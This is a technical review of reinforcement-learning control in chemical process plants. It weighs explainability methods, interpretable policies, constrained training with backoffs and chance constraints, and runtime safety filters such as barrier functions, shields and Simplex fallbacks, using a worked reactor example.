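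Part of the compressed-air analysis also loses information because the researchers calculated SHAP values for the sum of the policy's outputs. If an input raises one compressor's output by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, its contribution to the sum is zero. This may help explain why the compressor loads seemed unimportant, since they could mainly affect how the machines share the work. The network also has a memory, so tests on isolated states may not show how it responds to a sequence of events.

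A surrogate tree has a different weakness, which is that it can miss rare faults. Suppose a policy is sensible everywhere except in a band 0.02 K wide near x = 8, where it outputs u = −4. If engineers sample 1,000 states at random between −10 and 10 K, there is a 37 per cent chance that none falls in the band. If one does, a small tree will probably average that sample with its neighbours, so the fault won't appear in the explanation. Sampling from normal operation would be even more likely to miss the band, as the reactor almost never gets that hot.

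Counterfactuals depend on the simulator that produces them. The faulty model from the previous section, in which the reactor cools by itself, would predict that a reactor at 6 K falls to 2.7 K after one minute without extra cooling. An operator who trusted this prediction might conclude that the extra cooling was unnecessary.

An explanation can also be completely accurate without revealing that a policy is unsafe. The rule u = 0.08x cools the example reactor too weakly to prevent runaway, but its Shapley values show that cooling depends entirely on temperature and increases with it, which is what an engineer would hope to see.

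These methods do catch some gross errors. After only five rounds of training, the compressed-air policy's SHAP values ranked one compressor's load above the pressure, an obvious sign that something was wrong. But an implausible explanation is much stronger evidence against a policy than a plausible one is for it. The study goes too far when it treats plausible explanations as support for deployment in safety-critical plants, although it also calls for more work on rare conditions before that happens.

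### Do they help operators catch errors?

*Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) makes the common claim that explanation builds trust, and gives the example of a dashboard that helps experts analyse the phases of a batch reactor and highlights process variables. But higher trust is only useful if the system deserves it. Suppose a policy makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Without explanations, operators accept 80 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones. With explanations, they accept 88 and 9. Acceptance rises from 85 to 97 per cent, which would look like a success in a survey, but the number of errors reaching the plant nearly doubles.

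The compressed-air study reports no test with operators. Kim and colleagues report that their system chose the right explanation tool for 96.7 per cent of questions, but this does not measure whether anybody understood the policy better. Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, found that explanation methods rarely take account of what users already know about the process.

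The missing experiment would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could put known faults into a policy, give half the operators explanations, and count how many faults each group finds and how many good actions each group rejects. Until someone runs it on a realistic plant, explanations are best treated as a debugging tool for engineers, because they have shown some value for debugging but are unproven for operators under time pressure.

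### Making the policy readable from the start

The other remedy is to run a policy that people can read, so that engineers don't have to rely on a separate explanation matching the network. One way is to use the surrogate tree itself to control the plant. Differences between the tree and the network then matter only if they make control worse, and engineers can test the tree directly.

Researchers disagree about whether to copy a network or train the readable policy directly. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) argues for direct training, because a simple policy may need a very different strategy from a complex one. For example, a tree that imitates a network's finely graded valve movements may do badly, while a coarser strategy that suits the tree might do well. Direct training pursues the right objective, but it can be harder in practice.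 The vehicle-control team tried to train a table of actions from scratch, found the training very inefficient, and never beat their benchmark, whereas many of their networks were good.

A policy can also be written as a formula that engineers can read. *Trustworthy AI for Process Automation on a Chylla-Haase Polymerization Reactor* (2021) uses genetic programming, which builds new formulas by combining and altering the better ones from the previous round. Engineers can inspect the result and enter it into an ordinary control system. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why such formulas might improve on PID, which is linear, treats deviations above and below the setpoint alike, and does not plan ahead. A controller using a formula can cool a hot reactor more strongly than it warms a cold one.

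### A PID controller inside the policy

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, kept the PID controller and used a network to adjust its settings at every step. They simulated a stirred-tank reactor that turns a raw material into a product, which turns into waste if the reactor gets too hot. One PID loop controls the product concentration through the cooling temperature, and the other controls the volume through the feed rate. The network receives the current and two previous measurements and setpoints, and outputs the three settings of each loop.

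Changing the settings of an ordinary PID controller can make the valve jump. If the error is steady at 2 and the network doubles the proportional setting from 1 to 2, the proportional term leaps from 2 to 4. The researchers therefore used a version that calculates the change in the control input:

change in u = K(e − e₁) + (K/τᵢ)eΔt + Kτ_d(e − 2e₁ + e₂)/Δt.

Here e is the current error, e₁ and e₂ are the two previous errors, and Δt is the time step. K, τᵢ and τ_d are the settings for the proportional, integral and derivative terms. When the error is steady, e − e₁ is zero, so doubling K does not make the proportional term jump.

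The researchers compared this combined policy with a plain network that set the inputs directly and with a PID controller with fixed settings. In training, the plain network needed 128 neurons per layer to perform as well as the combined policy did with 16. The table shows the test rewards; values closer to zero are better.

| Test | PID with network | Network alone | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
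| Three setpoints, one outside the training range | −1.33 | −2.08 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured change in the feed | −1.38 | −1.76 | — |
| High concentration, original training | −4.04 | — | −6.81 |
| High concentration, extended training | −2.07 | — | — |

The PID structure helped most where the network had little relevant training, because the controller keeps responding to the measured error even when the network's settings are poor. But Bloor and colleagues call the advantage over fixed PID in normal operation marginal, and say it might be due to how they tuned the fixed controller.

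The high-concentration test shows that the structure does not guarantee stability. Above a cooling temperature of about 390 K, extra heat destroys more product than it creates, so a controller that keeps heating to raise the concentration lowers it instead. The fixed PID controller and the original combined policy both became unstable. Extending the training to this region led the network to reduce the proportional setting, which stabilised the reactor.

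Operators can read the controller settings on a screen, but they can't see why the network changes them. In one study, the permitted proportional setting for the concentration loop ran from −5 to 25, and a negative value reverses the direction of control. An operator who read "−3" could not tell from that number whether the network had correctly recognised the overheated region or made a dangerous mistake.

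### Recipes with learned numbers

Batch plants already have another readable structure, the *operation recipe*. It is a list of steps, such as "feed at this rate until the tank reaches this level, then hold this temperature", that conventional controllers carry out. Experts usually choose the numbers in these steps by experience. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) uses an RL policy to choose them instead.

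One study simulated an industrial polymerisation reactor with three control inputs and limits on several variables. The reactor follows a recipe with three phases and 14 numbers, which include how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to hold, how to tune the temperature controller and when to end a phase. A network chooses the numbers for each phase from the current state of the reactor, and PID controllers then run the whole phase, so an operator can read the plan for each phase and object before it starts.

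Brandner and Lucia tried three rewards (more product, shorter batches, or both), each with 96 combinations of training settings. They did the same for direct RL, in which the network sets the control inputs itself, and tested every policy on 50 batches with different starting conditions. Only 58 of the 288 direct policies finished every batch within five hours, and only two of those broke limits in fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded states. The better of the two broke them in 1.54 per cent, and its batches took longer than those of a recipe with fixed values chosen by hand.

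The best recipe policy for each reward broke no limits in the test and finished, on average, more than an hour sooner than the fixed recipe. A nonlinear MPC controller with an exact model was even faster. The recipes probably succeeded because they make learning much easier. A recipe policy makes 14 decisions in a batch, while the direct policy's violation figures imply about 410 steps. In addition, even a half-trained recipe policy keeps the temperature controllers running.

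The fixed recipe used reasonable numbers but not optimised ones, so part of the one-hour improvement might come from better fixed numbers, which a plant could use without running a network. Fifty batches without a violation are also compatible with a violation in about one batch in 17. The policies took up to 40,000 training iterations to converge. If each iteration sets one number, that is about 2,900 batches, so the method still needs a simulator. Brandner and Lucia plan to test it on real equipment.

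### What does readability cost?

In theory, a readable policy can't beat the best unrestricted network, because a large enough network can imitate any readable rule. For the example reactor, a three-rule tree could apply 3 units of cooling when the temperature is more than 1 K above setpoint, −3 units when it is more than 1 K below, and none otherwise. From within 1 K of setpoint, the temperature can rise to at most 1.05 + 0.5 = 1.55 K above it, and the next step brings it back below 0.63 K. The tree therefore keeps the reactor within 1.55 K of setpoint, compared with 1.11 K for u = x and 0.5 K for u = 2.1x. It is less precise than either, but any engineer can check its safety argument in a minute.

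In practice, RL often fails to find the best network. In both the recipe study and the PID study, the readable structure beat the unrestricted network because it was easier to train. These results come from only two simulated reactors, and better training might reverse them. But they show that engineers shouldn't assume they must give up performance for readability, especially when existing controllers contain much of what a policy would have to learn.

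The drawback is likely to be greater where no good structure exists. At one of the coal-fired power stations in the previous section, a tree or formula that used all of the hundred or more inputs would be too long for anyone to follow.

### Why do plants accept MPC?

Defenders of neural policies can reply that few operators understand MPC either. Nobody can check its optimisation by hand, yet refineries have relied on it for decades. This reply has some force, but MPC is not fully accepted either, since some operators switch it off.

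MPC gives engineers more to inspect than a network does. They can read from its model how strongly each output responds to each input, and compare that with a plant test. Its limits and priorities are separate numbers that they can change. MPC also calculates a plan, whereas the action of a direct RL policy gives no information about future decisions, as Brandner and Lucia note.

A plan lets operators check the controller against the plant. If the example reactor is 8 K too hot, a network would show only "u = 4", while an MPC controller might show full cooling and predicted temperatures of 6.4, 4.7 and 3.0 K above setpoint over the next three minutes. The worst disturbance could raise the first figure to 6.9 K. If the temperature after one minute is 7.5 K above setpoint, the operator knows that the cooling, the sensor or the model is at fault, and can act while the reactor is still below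 its limit.

Engineers could add a similar display to a learned policy by running it forward in a simulator from the current state. Operators could then compare the prediction with the plant every minute, and would have good reason to trust the policy less when the prediction failed, even though they still could not read the network. Shapley values cannot be checked this way, because no later measurement can contradict them.

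## What does training under constraints guarantee?

A policy must keep the plant within its limits, whether or not engineers can read it. Standard RL only maximises reward, so a limit has no effect on the policy unless engineers build it into the training.

### Penalties in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract a penalty β from the reward whenever the plant exceeds a limit. Suppose the example reactor makes more product the hotter it runs, and each minute earns one point per kelvin above setpoint. The policy picks a target up to 12 K above setpoint, and the fixed loop from the first section holds the temperature near it. The random disturbances from the second section scatter the temperature around the target with a standard deviation of 0.35 K.

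If the penalty weight β is 2, the best policy aims for 12 K and always exceeds the 10 K limit, because the extra product is worth more than the penalty. If β is 5, the best target is 9.3 K, and the reactor exceeds the limit for about 27 minutes a day. If β is 100, the best target is 9.1 K, and the reactor exceeds the limit for about one minute every two days. An engineer could not have predicted these rates from the weights alone, because they also depend on the size of the disturbances and the value of the product. A weight that works this year may therefore not work next year.

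A very large penalty weight makes learning harder. With β at 100, an agent using the best target incurs the penalty about once in 3,000 minutes, so it needs a lot of data to learn how close to the limit it can go. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) write in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* that too large a weight tends to make the policy overcautious, while too small a weight makes it ignore the limits.

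### Limiting the average

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps violations separate from the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The aim is to

maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d,

where E is the average over many runs, r is the reward and c is a safety cost, such as 1 for each minute over the limit and 0 otherwise. A plant with several limits has a cost and a threshold d for each. With γ = 0.99 the discount weights add up to 100, so d = 1 allows violations in about 1 per cent of minutes. The discounting has an awkward effect on safety, because a violation eight hours ahead counts for less than a hundredth of a violation now.

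Lagrangian methods solve this problem by letting the penalty weight adjust itself. The weight, called a multiplier and written λ, starts at some value, often zero. The algorithm trains the policy on the modified reward r − λc, then measures how often the new policy breaks the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − allowed cost)).

The step size η sets how fast the weight λ changes. Too many violations raise λ and too few lower it. The algorithm alternates between the two updates until both settle.

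If the example reactor may exceed its limit in 1 per cent of minutes, λ settles at about 7.7 without anyone having to guess the value, but the reactor exceeds its limit too often before then. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 1, and each round of training finds the best policy for the current λ. The first three policies keep the reactor over its limit all the time. The fourth does so in about 4 per cent of minutes, and the algorithm needs hundreds more rounds to approach 1 per cent. If η is 100, λ jumps to 99 after one round and then falls by only about 1 per round, so the policy is overcautious for a long time.

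The multiplier accumulates past error, like the integral term of a PID controller, and can overshoot for the same reason. The PC-Gym paper by Bloor and colleagues mentions a variant that adds a proportional term.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) introduced an algorithm, CPO, that tries to stay near the limit throughout training by changing the policy only a little at a time. It runs the current policy π and estimates the *advantage* A of each action, which is how much more return the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. It estimates the extra safety cost, A_c, in the same way. Then it searches for a new policy π′ that maximises

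average of [π′(u | x) / π(u | x)] × A(x, u)

while meeting two conditions:

current expected cost + 1/(1 − γ) × average of [π′(u | x) / π(u | x)] × A_c(x, u) ≤ d

average divergence between π and π′ ≤ δ.

The ratio of probabilities reweights the old policy's data, as in the importance weighting described earlier. The divergence measures how much the two policies' choices differ, and capping it keeps predictions from the reweighted data reasonably accurate. *TRC* (2023) explains that CPO solves the problem approximately, using linear estimates of the reward and cost and a quadratic estimate of the divergence.

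The paper proves that one exact update can exceed the limit on expected cost by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose the next action. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 140. A reactor that is over its limit in every minute has a total cost of only 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing. The paper also derives a more cautious update with stronger guarantees, but its steps are too small to be practical.

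CPO may still perform much better than its bound guarantees. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024), which applies CPO to a control task, reports that the method generally enforces constraints better than Lagrangian-type methods without giving up much reward.

### What an average permits

A constraint on average cost allows long violations if they are rare. A reactor that exceeds its limit for one minute every day has the same average violation time as one that stays within the limit for 99 days and then exceeds it for 100 minutes on the hundredth. Apart from discounting, a CMDP that uses violation time as its cost treats the two as equally safe.

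The difference matters if the reaction can run away. Without cooling, the example reactor goes from 10 K to above 30 K in 23 minutes, and at that point even full cooling may not bring it back.

Engineers can penalise large or long excursions more heavily, but the constraint still applies to an average. They can instead limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst 1 per cent of days, it is one minute for the first reactor and 100 minutes for the second. *TRC* combines this measure with CPO's small steps, but the safety it offers is still statistical.

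### Limiting the probability

A *chance constraint* limits how likely a violation is. It can apply to each step separately:

P(x ≤ 10 at step t) ≥ 1 − α, for every t.

Or it can apply jointly to a whole run:

P(x ≤ 10 at every step from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − α.

Limiting the risk of a constraint violation at each step guarantees much less than applying the same limit to a whole run. If each step carries an independent 1 per cent risk, the chance of at least one violation in 60 steps is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45 per cent. Keeping the risk over all 60 steps to 1 per cent requires a risk of at most about 0.017 per cent at each step.

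A joint constraint means little unless the period it covers is stated. At a 1 per cent risk per four-hour batch, a plant that runs six batches a day should expect about 22 batches a year to violate the constraint. For plants that run continuously, *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) requires the limit to hold indefinitely with a stated probability. The paper calls such problems "notoriously difficult", partly because the best policy may have to choose some actions at random and depend on the plant's history.

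Under a joint constraint, a run counts as failed from its first violation. After that, the constraint alone gives a policy that remembers the violation no further incentive to bring the temperature back down. Engineers therefore still need to penalize the size or duration of violations.

### Backoffs

A common way to meet a chance constraint is to train against a stricter limit than the real one. The difference is the *backoff*. If the real constraint is g(x) ≤ 0, the policy trains with

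g(x) + b ≤ 0,

where b is the backoff. For the example reactor, g(x) = x − 10, so a backoff of 1 K means training with a limit of 9 K. In the simplest version, the policy keeps the average temperature at or below the stricter limit, and b is large enough to cover the scatter around that average.

With the fixed loop and the random disturbances described above, the temperature is more than 0.73 K above its target in 1 per cent of minutes. A backoff of 0.73 K therefore gives a 1 per cent risk of violating the limit in any one minute. The chance of at least one violation in an hour is about 38 per cent. It would be 45 per cent if the minutes were independent, but hot minutes tend to come together.

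Engineers can use Boole's inequality to limit the risk over the whole hour. The chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent. Dividing a 1 per cent risk equally among 60 minutes gives 0.017 per cent per minute, which requires a backoff of 0.92 K.

| Requirement | Backoff (K) | Highest target (K) |
|---|---|---|
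| 1% risk in any one minute | 0.73 | 9.27 |
| At most 1% risk in any one hour | 0.92 | 9.08 |
| No violation for any disturbance up to 0.5 | 1.11 | 8.89 |

Guaranteeing that this reactor never violates its safety constraint requires only 0.19 K more backoff than accepting a 1 per cent risk of violation per hour, so there is little reason to accept the risk. The guarantee is possible because the disturbance has a known maximum. Many process models assume normally distributed disturbances, which have no maximum, so under those models no backoff can reduce the risk to zero.

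With a neural-network policy, the scatter depends on the policy, and the policy depends on the backoffs used in training, so engineers have to find the policy and backoffs together. Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, do this by repeated training. They first train a policy without backoffs and simulate many batches. For each limit and time step, the initial backoff is the gap between the average of g and a high percentile of g. They then multiply the backoffs by an adjustable factor, retrain, simulate 1,000 batches and count how many stay within every limit. An optimisation routine picks the next factor. Each round starts from an earlier policy, and their examples needed no more than 13 rounds.

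The count gives only an estimate of the policy's true success rate, so the researchers calculate a lower confidence bound on that rate. If all 1,000 batches succeed, for instance, they can be 99 per cent confident that the policy succeeds in at least 99.5 per cent of batches. The method aims to raise this lower bound, not the raw count, to the target.

### Results on simulated processes

Petsagkourakis and colleagues tested the method on a simulated bioreactor that makes phycocyanin, a natural colouring, with limits on the nitrate concentration and the ratio of product to biomass. In one test, the equations were known but some of their parameters were uncertain. In another, they trained the policy on a Gaussian-process model fitted to only eight batches. In their earlier study of the same process, they adjusted the backoffs by repeatedly halving the search range. The final product concentration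 in that study fell from 0.172 to 0.159 when they added backoffs.

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, applied backoffs to Q-learning. For each limit, they trained an extra network to predict the worst violation at any later point in the batch. The controller then chooses the action with the highest estimated return among those for which

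predicted worst violation + backoff ≤ 0.

Looking ahead matters because an action can be harmless now and still make a later constraint violation unavoidable. The method was tested on the phycocyanin process and on the semi-batch reactor described earlier, which has limits of 420 K and 800 litres.

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, dealt with the possibility that the training model is wrong. They fitted a Gaussian process to 32 simulated batches of an algal process that makes lutein, trained the policy on it, and penalised the policy for entering states where the model was uncertain. Their formula for the backoff is

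b = ξ × √((1 − ι) / ι) × standard deviation,

where ι is the permitted risk for one limit and ξ is a factor between 0 and 1. The square root comes from the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance and is therefore very cautious. On the example reactor with a 1 per cent risk, it gives 3.4 K, three times what the worst possible disturbances require. In the lutein study it gives 55 standard deviations. The researchers therefore reduce the backoff by tuning ξ, which means that the assurance comes from simulating the tuned policy and no longer from the inequality.

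The table gives the percentage of simulated batches that broke at least one limit. NMPC is nonlinear MPC. The last column compares the product made with and without backoffs.

| Study and process | Allowed | RL without backoffs | RL with backoffs | NMPC | Product lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, known equations | 1 | 49 | 0 | — | 2% |
| Petsagkourakis and colleagues, fitted model | 5 | 76 | 3 | — | 11% |
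| Pan and colleagues, phycocyanin | 1 | 82 | 1 | 53 | 2% |
| Pan and colleagues, semi-batch reactor | 10 | 44 | 9 | 66 | 22% |
| Mowbray and colleagues, lutein | 0.1 | — | 0 | 85 | — |

Backoffs clearly work in these simulations, but they reduce the amount of product by between 2 and 22 per cent. The semi-batch reactor is the most relevant case for safety, because its temperature limit is there to prevent an accident. It is also the least reassuring case. Even with a fifth less product, the reactor overheated under the policy in about one batch in 11, or roughly once every two days at six batches a day.

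The comparison with NMPC unfairly favors RL. In both studies, the NMPC controller used average values for the model's uncertain parameters and ran the process right up to the limit, so random variation pushed many batches over it. Engineers can also add backoffs to an MPC controller, and the RL researchers borrowed the idea from that field. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not represent the best available methods. Their NMPC controller also often failed to find any solution that met the limits, which explains much of its poor performance. A fair test would compare RL with MPC that accounts for uncertainty, but none of these studies does so.

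The zero violations recorded for lutein also do not establish that the violation rate met the target of 0.1 per cent. A run of 500 simulated batches without a violation shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the rate is below about 0.6 per cent.

None of these studies used a real plant. Mowbray and colleagues tested their policy on a "real" process that is a second simulation, with the original equations and uncertain parameters. This simulation differs from the model used to train the policy, and results from the two agreed closely. But the training batches came from this second simulation, so the test could not include faults or effects that its equations leave out. Petsagkourakis and colleagues listed experimental verification as future work.

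### Recent results

Simulating each candidate policy separately is wasteful, because the data collected to check one policy do not directly certify another. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, present an algorithm that reuses the data. It gives each run a safety budget and subtracts an amount for every violation. It then works backwards from the end of the run to calculate, for each state, the probability that the budget will run out. Where the data leave the plant's behaviour uncertain, it assumes the most dangerous behaviour consistent with them. The resulting bound on risk holds for every policy in the chosen set at once, including one that the algorithm selects after seeing the data.

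Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples required is

S × A × [1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²)],

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, ε is the permitted loss of return and ρ is a margin in the violation probability. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Suppose engineers divided the example reactor's temperature into 100 levels and its cooling into 10, with γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01. The safety term alone would then come to a billion samples, or 1,900 years of operation at one a minute.

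The theorem also assumes that the algorithm can sample any action in any state any number of times, including full heating at 9.9 K. That is reasonable in a simulator but not on a plant. The proof also assumes a finite number of states, a small number of possible next states, and a planner that can solve the resulting optimisation problem. Lu and Yi tested their algorithms in simulation, on artificial problems and on energy storage in a small benchmark power grid.

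Other researchers are modifying the algorithms directly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on CPO's limited steps and takes its name from the inequality that Mowbray and colleagues used for their backoffs. The survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a controller by Burtea and Tsay that solves a constrained optimisation over the learned value network at every step, so that each action satisfies the known constraints. This gives a stronger guarantee than a penalty, but only for limits that engineers can write as formulas, and it requires some of the run-time computation that RL was meant to avoid.

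### When each guarantee holds

None of these methods keeps a plant within its limits while the policy is learning. Penalties and Lagrangian methods respond to violations after they happen. CPO bounds only the average constraint cost during training, and the bound can be too loose to rule anything out. The backoff methods let the policy break limits freely during training, which is acceptable because the training takes place in a simulator.

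The Lagrangian guarantee applies only once the policy and the multiplier have both converged. If a team stops training earlier, the policy has whatever violation rate it had reached by then. Backoff methods depend less on convergence, because the team checks the finished policy in final simulations, however well it was trained.

That check becomes less reliable when engineers apply it to many policies. If they test 13 slightly unsafe policies, each with a 1 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 12 per cent chance that at least one passes. They should therefore test the chosen policy again on fresh simulations.

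The simulated probabilities apply to the plant only if the model is right. Suppose deposits reduce the effect of cooling on the example reactor by 10 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.45, while the target stays at 9.08 K. The risk of a violation in any hour rises from at most 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even the backoff of 1.11 K no longer guarantees safety, because the worst disturbances can now take the temperature to 10.25 K.

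The disturbance model matters as much as the reactor model. The 0.92 K backoff assumes that the disturbance changes at random every minute. If a warm feed holds the disturbance at 0.5, the temperature settles at 10.19 K and stays over the limit until the feed cools. The 1.11 K backoff covers this case. More training in the same simulator would not reveal the deposits or the warm feed, so protecting against them requires measurements on the plant itself.

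## Can a safety filter make an untrusted policy safe?

Constrained training is meant to produce a policy that respects the plant's limits by itself. A safety filter instead sits between an unproven policy and the valves. At every step it takes the latest measurements, checks the proposed action against a model of the plant, and changes the action if it could lead to a violation. Engineers then have to prove only that the filter works, and a filter is usually far simpler than a neural network. Their proof covers any policy, so it holds after retraining and also during the early stages of learning, when constrained training offers no protection.

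### States from which the plant can stay safe

A filter that only checks whether the next state is within the limits may act too late. A filter has to keep the plant inside a *controlled invariant set*, a set of states from each of which some permitted action keeps the next state in the set. Plants need the robust version, in which that action must keep the next state in the set for every disturbance within a stated range.

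For the example reactor, the states with x ≤ 10 form a controlled invariant set. At 10 K, full cooling brings the temperature down to at most 9 K, even under the worst disturbance. If the limit were 40 K instead, the states with x ≤ 40 would not form a controlled invariant set, because above 30 K full cooling cannot overcome the worst disturbance. The largest such set would be x ≤ 30. A filter that only compared the next temperature with 40 K could let the reactor reach 35 K, and 15 minutes later the temperature could exceed the limit even with the cooling valve fully open.

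With the real limit of 10 K, the filter must make sure that

1.05x − 0.5u + 0.5 ≤ 10, or u ≥ 2.1x − 19.

If the proposed action satisfies this, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the smallest u that satisfies it. At x = 9.5, a proposed u = 0 becomes 0.95, and the worst possible next state is exactly 10. Below 7.1 K the filter never intervenes, because even u = −4 is safe there.

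Finding the safe set is much harder for a plant with many variables. Dividing just six variables into 100 levels each gives a trillion combinations to check. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) observe in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that earlier methods for calculating safe sets either scale poorly or handle only simple models. The methods below differ mainly in how they avoid or simplify that calculation.

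### Control barrier functions

A *control barrier function* h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the reactor, h = 10 − x, the distance to the limit. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that at every state some action satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The plant may approach the boundary quickly while it is far away, but the permitted speed falls to zero as it gets there. The filter then chooses the u that minimises

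½ (u − proposed action)²

subject to that condition. When the inputs enter the plant's equations linearly, this is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

The example controller acts once a minute, so its version of the condition limits the share of the remaining distance that the reactor may use up in one step:

next h ≥ (1 − η)h, with η between 0 and 1.

The filter above has η = 1. With η = 0.5, the condition becomes u ≥ 1.1x − 9. The filter can then intervene from 4.5 K upwards and changes the cooling more gradually, but the plant loses some production. If a policy always proposes the least possible cooling and there is no disturbance, the filter holds the reactor at 9.5 K with η = 1 and at 9 K with η = 0.5.

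Ames and colleagues prove that the condition keeps the plant in the set and drives it back if noise or a modelling error pushes it out. With η = 0.5, a reactor at 11 K is at most 10.5 K a minute later. However, the simplest form of the calculation assumes that the inputs have no limits. If the reactor's limit were 40 K and an engineer chose h = 40 − x, the filter would need u = 5 at the boundary, but the valve stops at 4. Engineers therefore have to choose an h whose safe set the real valves can maintain.

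### Predictive safety filters

A *predictive safety filter* does not need the whole set in advance. It looks for a backup plan at each step, as an MPC controller would, but with a different objective. In the simplest version by Wabersich and Zeilinger, the filter chooses a sequence of inputs u₀, u₁, … that minimises

|proposed action − u₀|

subject to these conditions:

- each predicted state follows from the one before according to the model;
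- every predicted state and input stays within its limits;
- the last predicted state lies in a small *terminal set*, where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.

If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it applies the nearest action that can. When no full-length plan exists, the filter continues with the remainder of the last successful plan. By the time that plan runs out, the plant is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

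Engineers must choose how far ahead the filter plans. Suppose again that the reactor's limit is 40 K, and that the terminal set is x ≤ 10. Under the worst disturbance, full cooling can bring the reactor back to 10 K within 20 minutes from at most 22.5 K, and within 60 minutes from at most 28.9 K. A longer plan therefore gives the policy more freedom but takes more computation.

The full method allows for errors in the model by tightening the limits along the plan. At step i, it reduces each limit by the fraction

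εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ),

where ε reflects the size of the model error and ρ, between 0 and 1, how slowly feedback can correct a deviation. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the plant then stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability, provided that a first plan exists and the model error stays within its assumed bound with that probability.

The test used a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the filter tightened the limits by 2 per cent at the first predicted step and by 38 per cent at the twentieth. A simple learning algorithm succeeded after eight attempts without a violation, but the same algorithm broke the limits when it ran without a filter. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

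### Shields for on/off decisions

Many plant decisions are discrete, such as whether to open a valve or start a pump. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a filter for such decisions, called a *shield*, with a 100-litre hot-water tank. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the inlet valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and the outflow is between 0 and 1.

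The algorithm that builds the shield treats the problem as a game between the controller and the plant. It combines the safety rules with a coarse model of the tank, which gives 602 game states. It then finds every state from which the controller can avoid a violation whatever the plant does, and permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow opening the valve at 94 litres, but the shield forbids opening it above 93 because three seconds of maximum inflow from 94 litres could fill the tank.

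A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the agent can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. The guarantee holds only if the coarse model includes everything the real tank can do. For example, if the inflow ever reached 3 litres a second, the tank could overflow starting from 93 litres.

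### Switching to a trusted controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor hands the plant over to a trusted fallback controller when the untrusted one becomes dangerous, rather than adjusting the proposed action. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, designed it to let factories try new control software without stopping production. They describe a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down. A plant manager considering a learned policy has much the same worry.

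*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies this design to learned controllers, and explains that the fallback can perform worse than the controller it replaces, as long as it is safe from every state in which it might take over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls these states *recoverable*. For the example reactor, the rule u = x, capped at the valve's maximum of 4, keeps any temperature up to 10 K within the limit, so all those states are recoverable.

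The monitor must switch before the plant leaves the recoverable set. A common technique is to shrink that set by the furthest the plant can move in one step. The example reactor could go from 7.1 K to 10 K in a minute if the policy chose u = −4 during the worst disturbance, so the monitor would have to switch at 7.1 K. It could leave the policy in control for longer if it checked the proposed action as well as the temperature.

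Engineers disagree about how much verification the fallback needs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school of thought that requires extensive verification of the fallback and the switching logic, and another that does not assume the fallback is safe. Process plants have an advantage because the fallback can be the PID loop that has run the unit for years. But that loop's record comes from ordinary conditions, and the monitor may switch to it when the reactor is much closer to the limit than it has ever been under the loop's control.

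### When the model is wrong

Suppose deposits reduce the effect of each unit of cooling on the example reactor from 0.5 to 0.3 K, but the filter still uses the old figure. At x = 9.5 it again changes u = 0 to 0.95. The worst next temperature is now 9.975 − 0.285 + 0.5 = 10.19 K, which violates the limit. Raising u to about 1.58 would have kept the reactor within its limit, but the filter underestimated the cooling needed.

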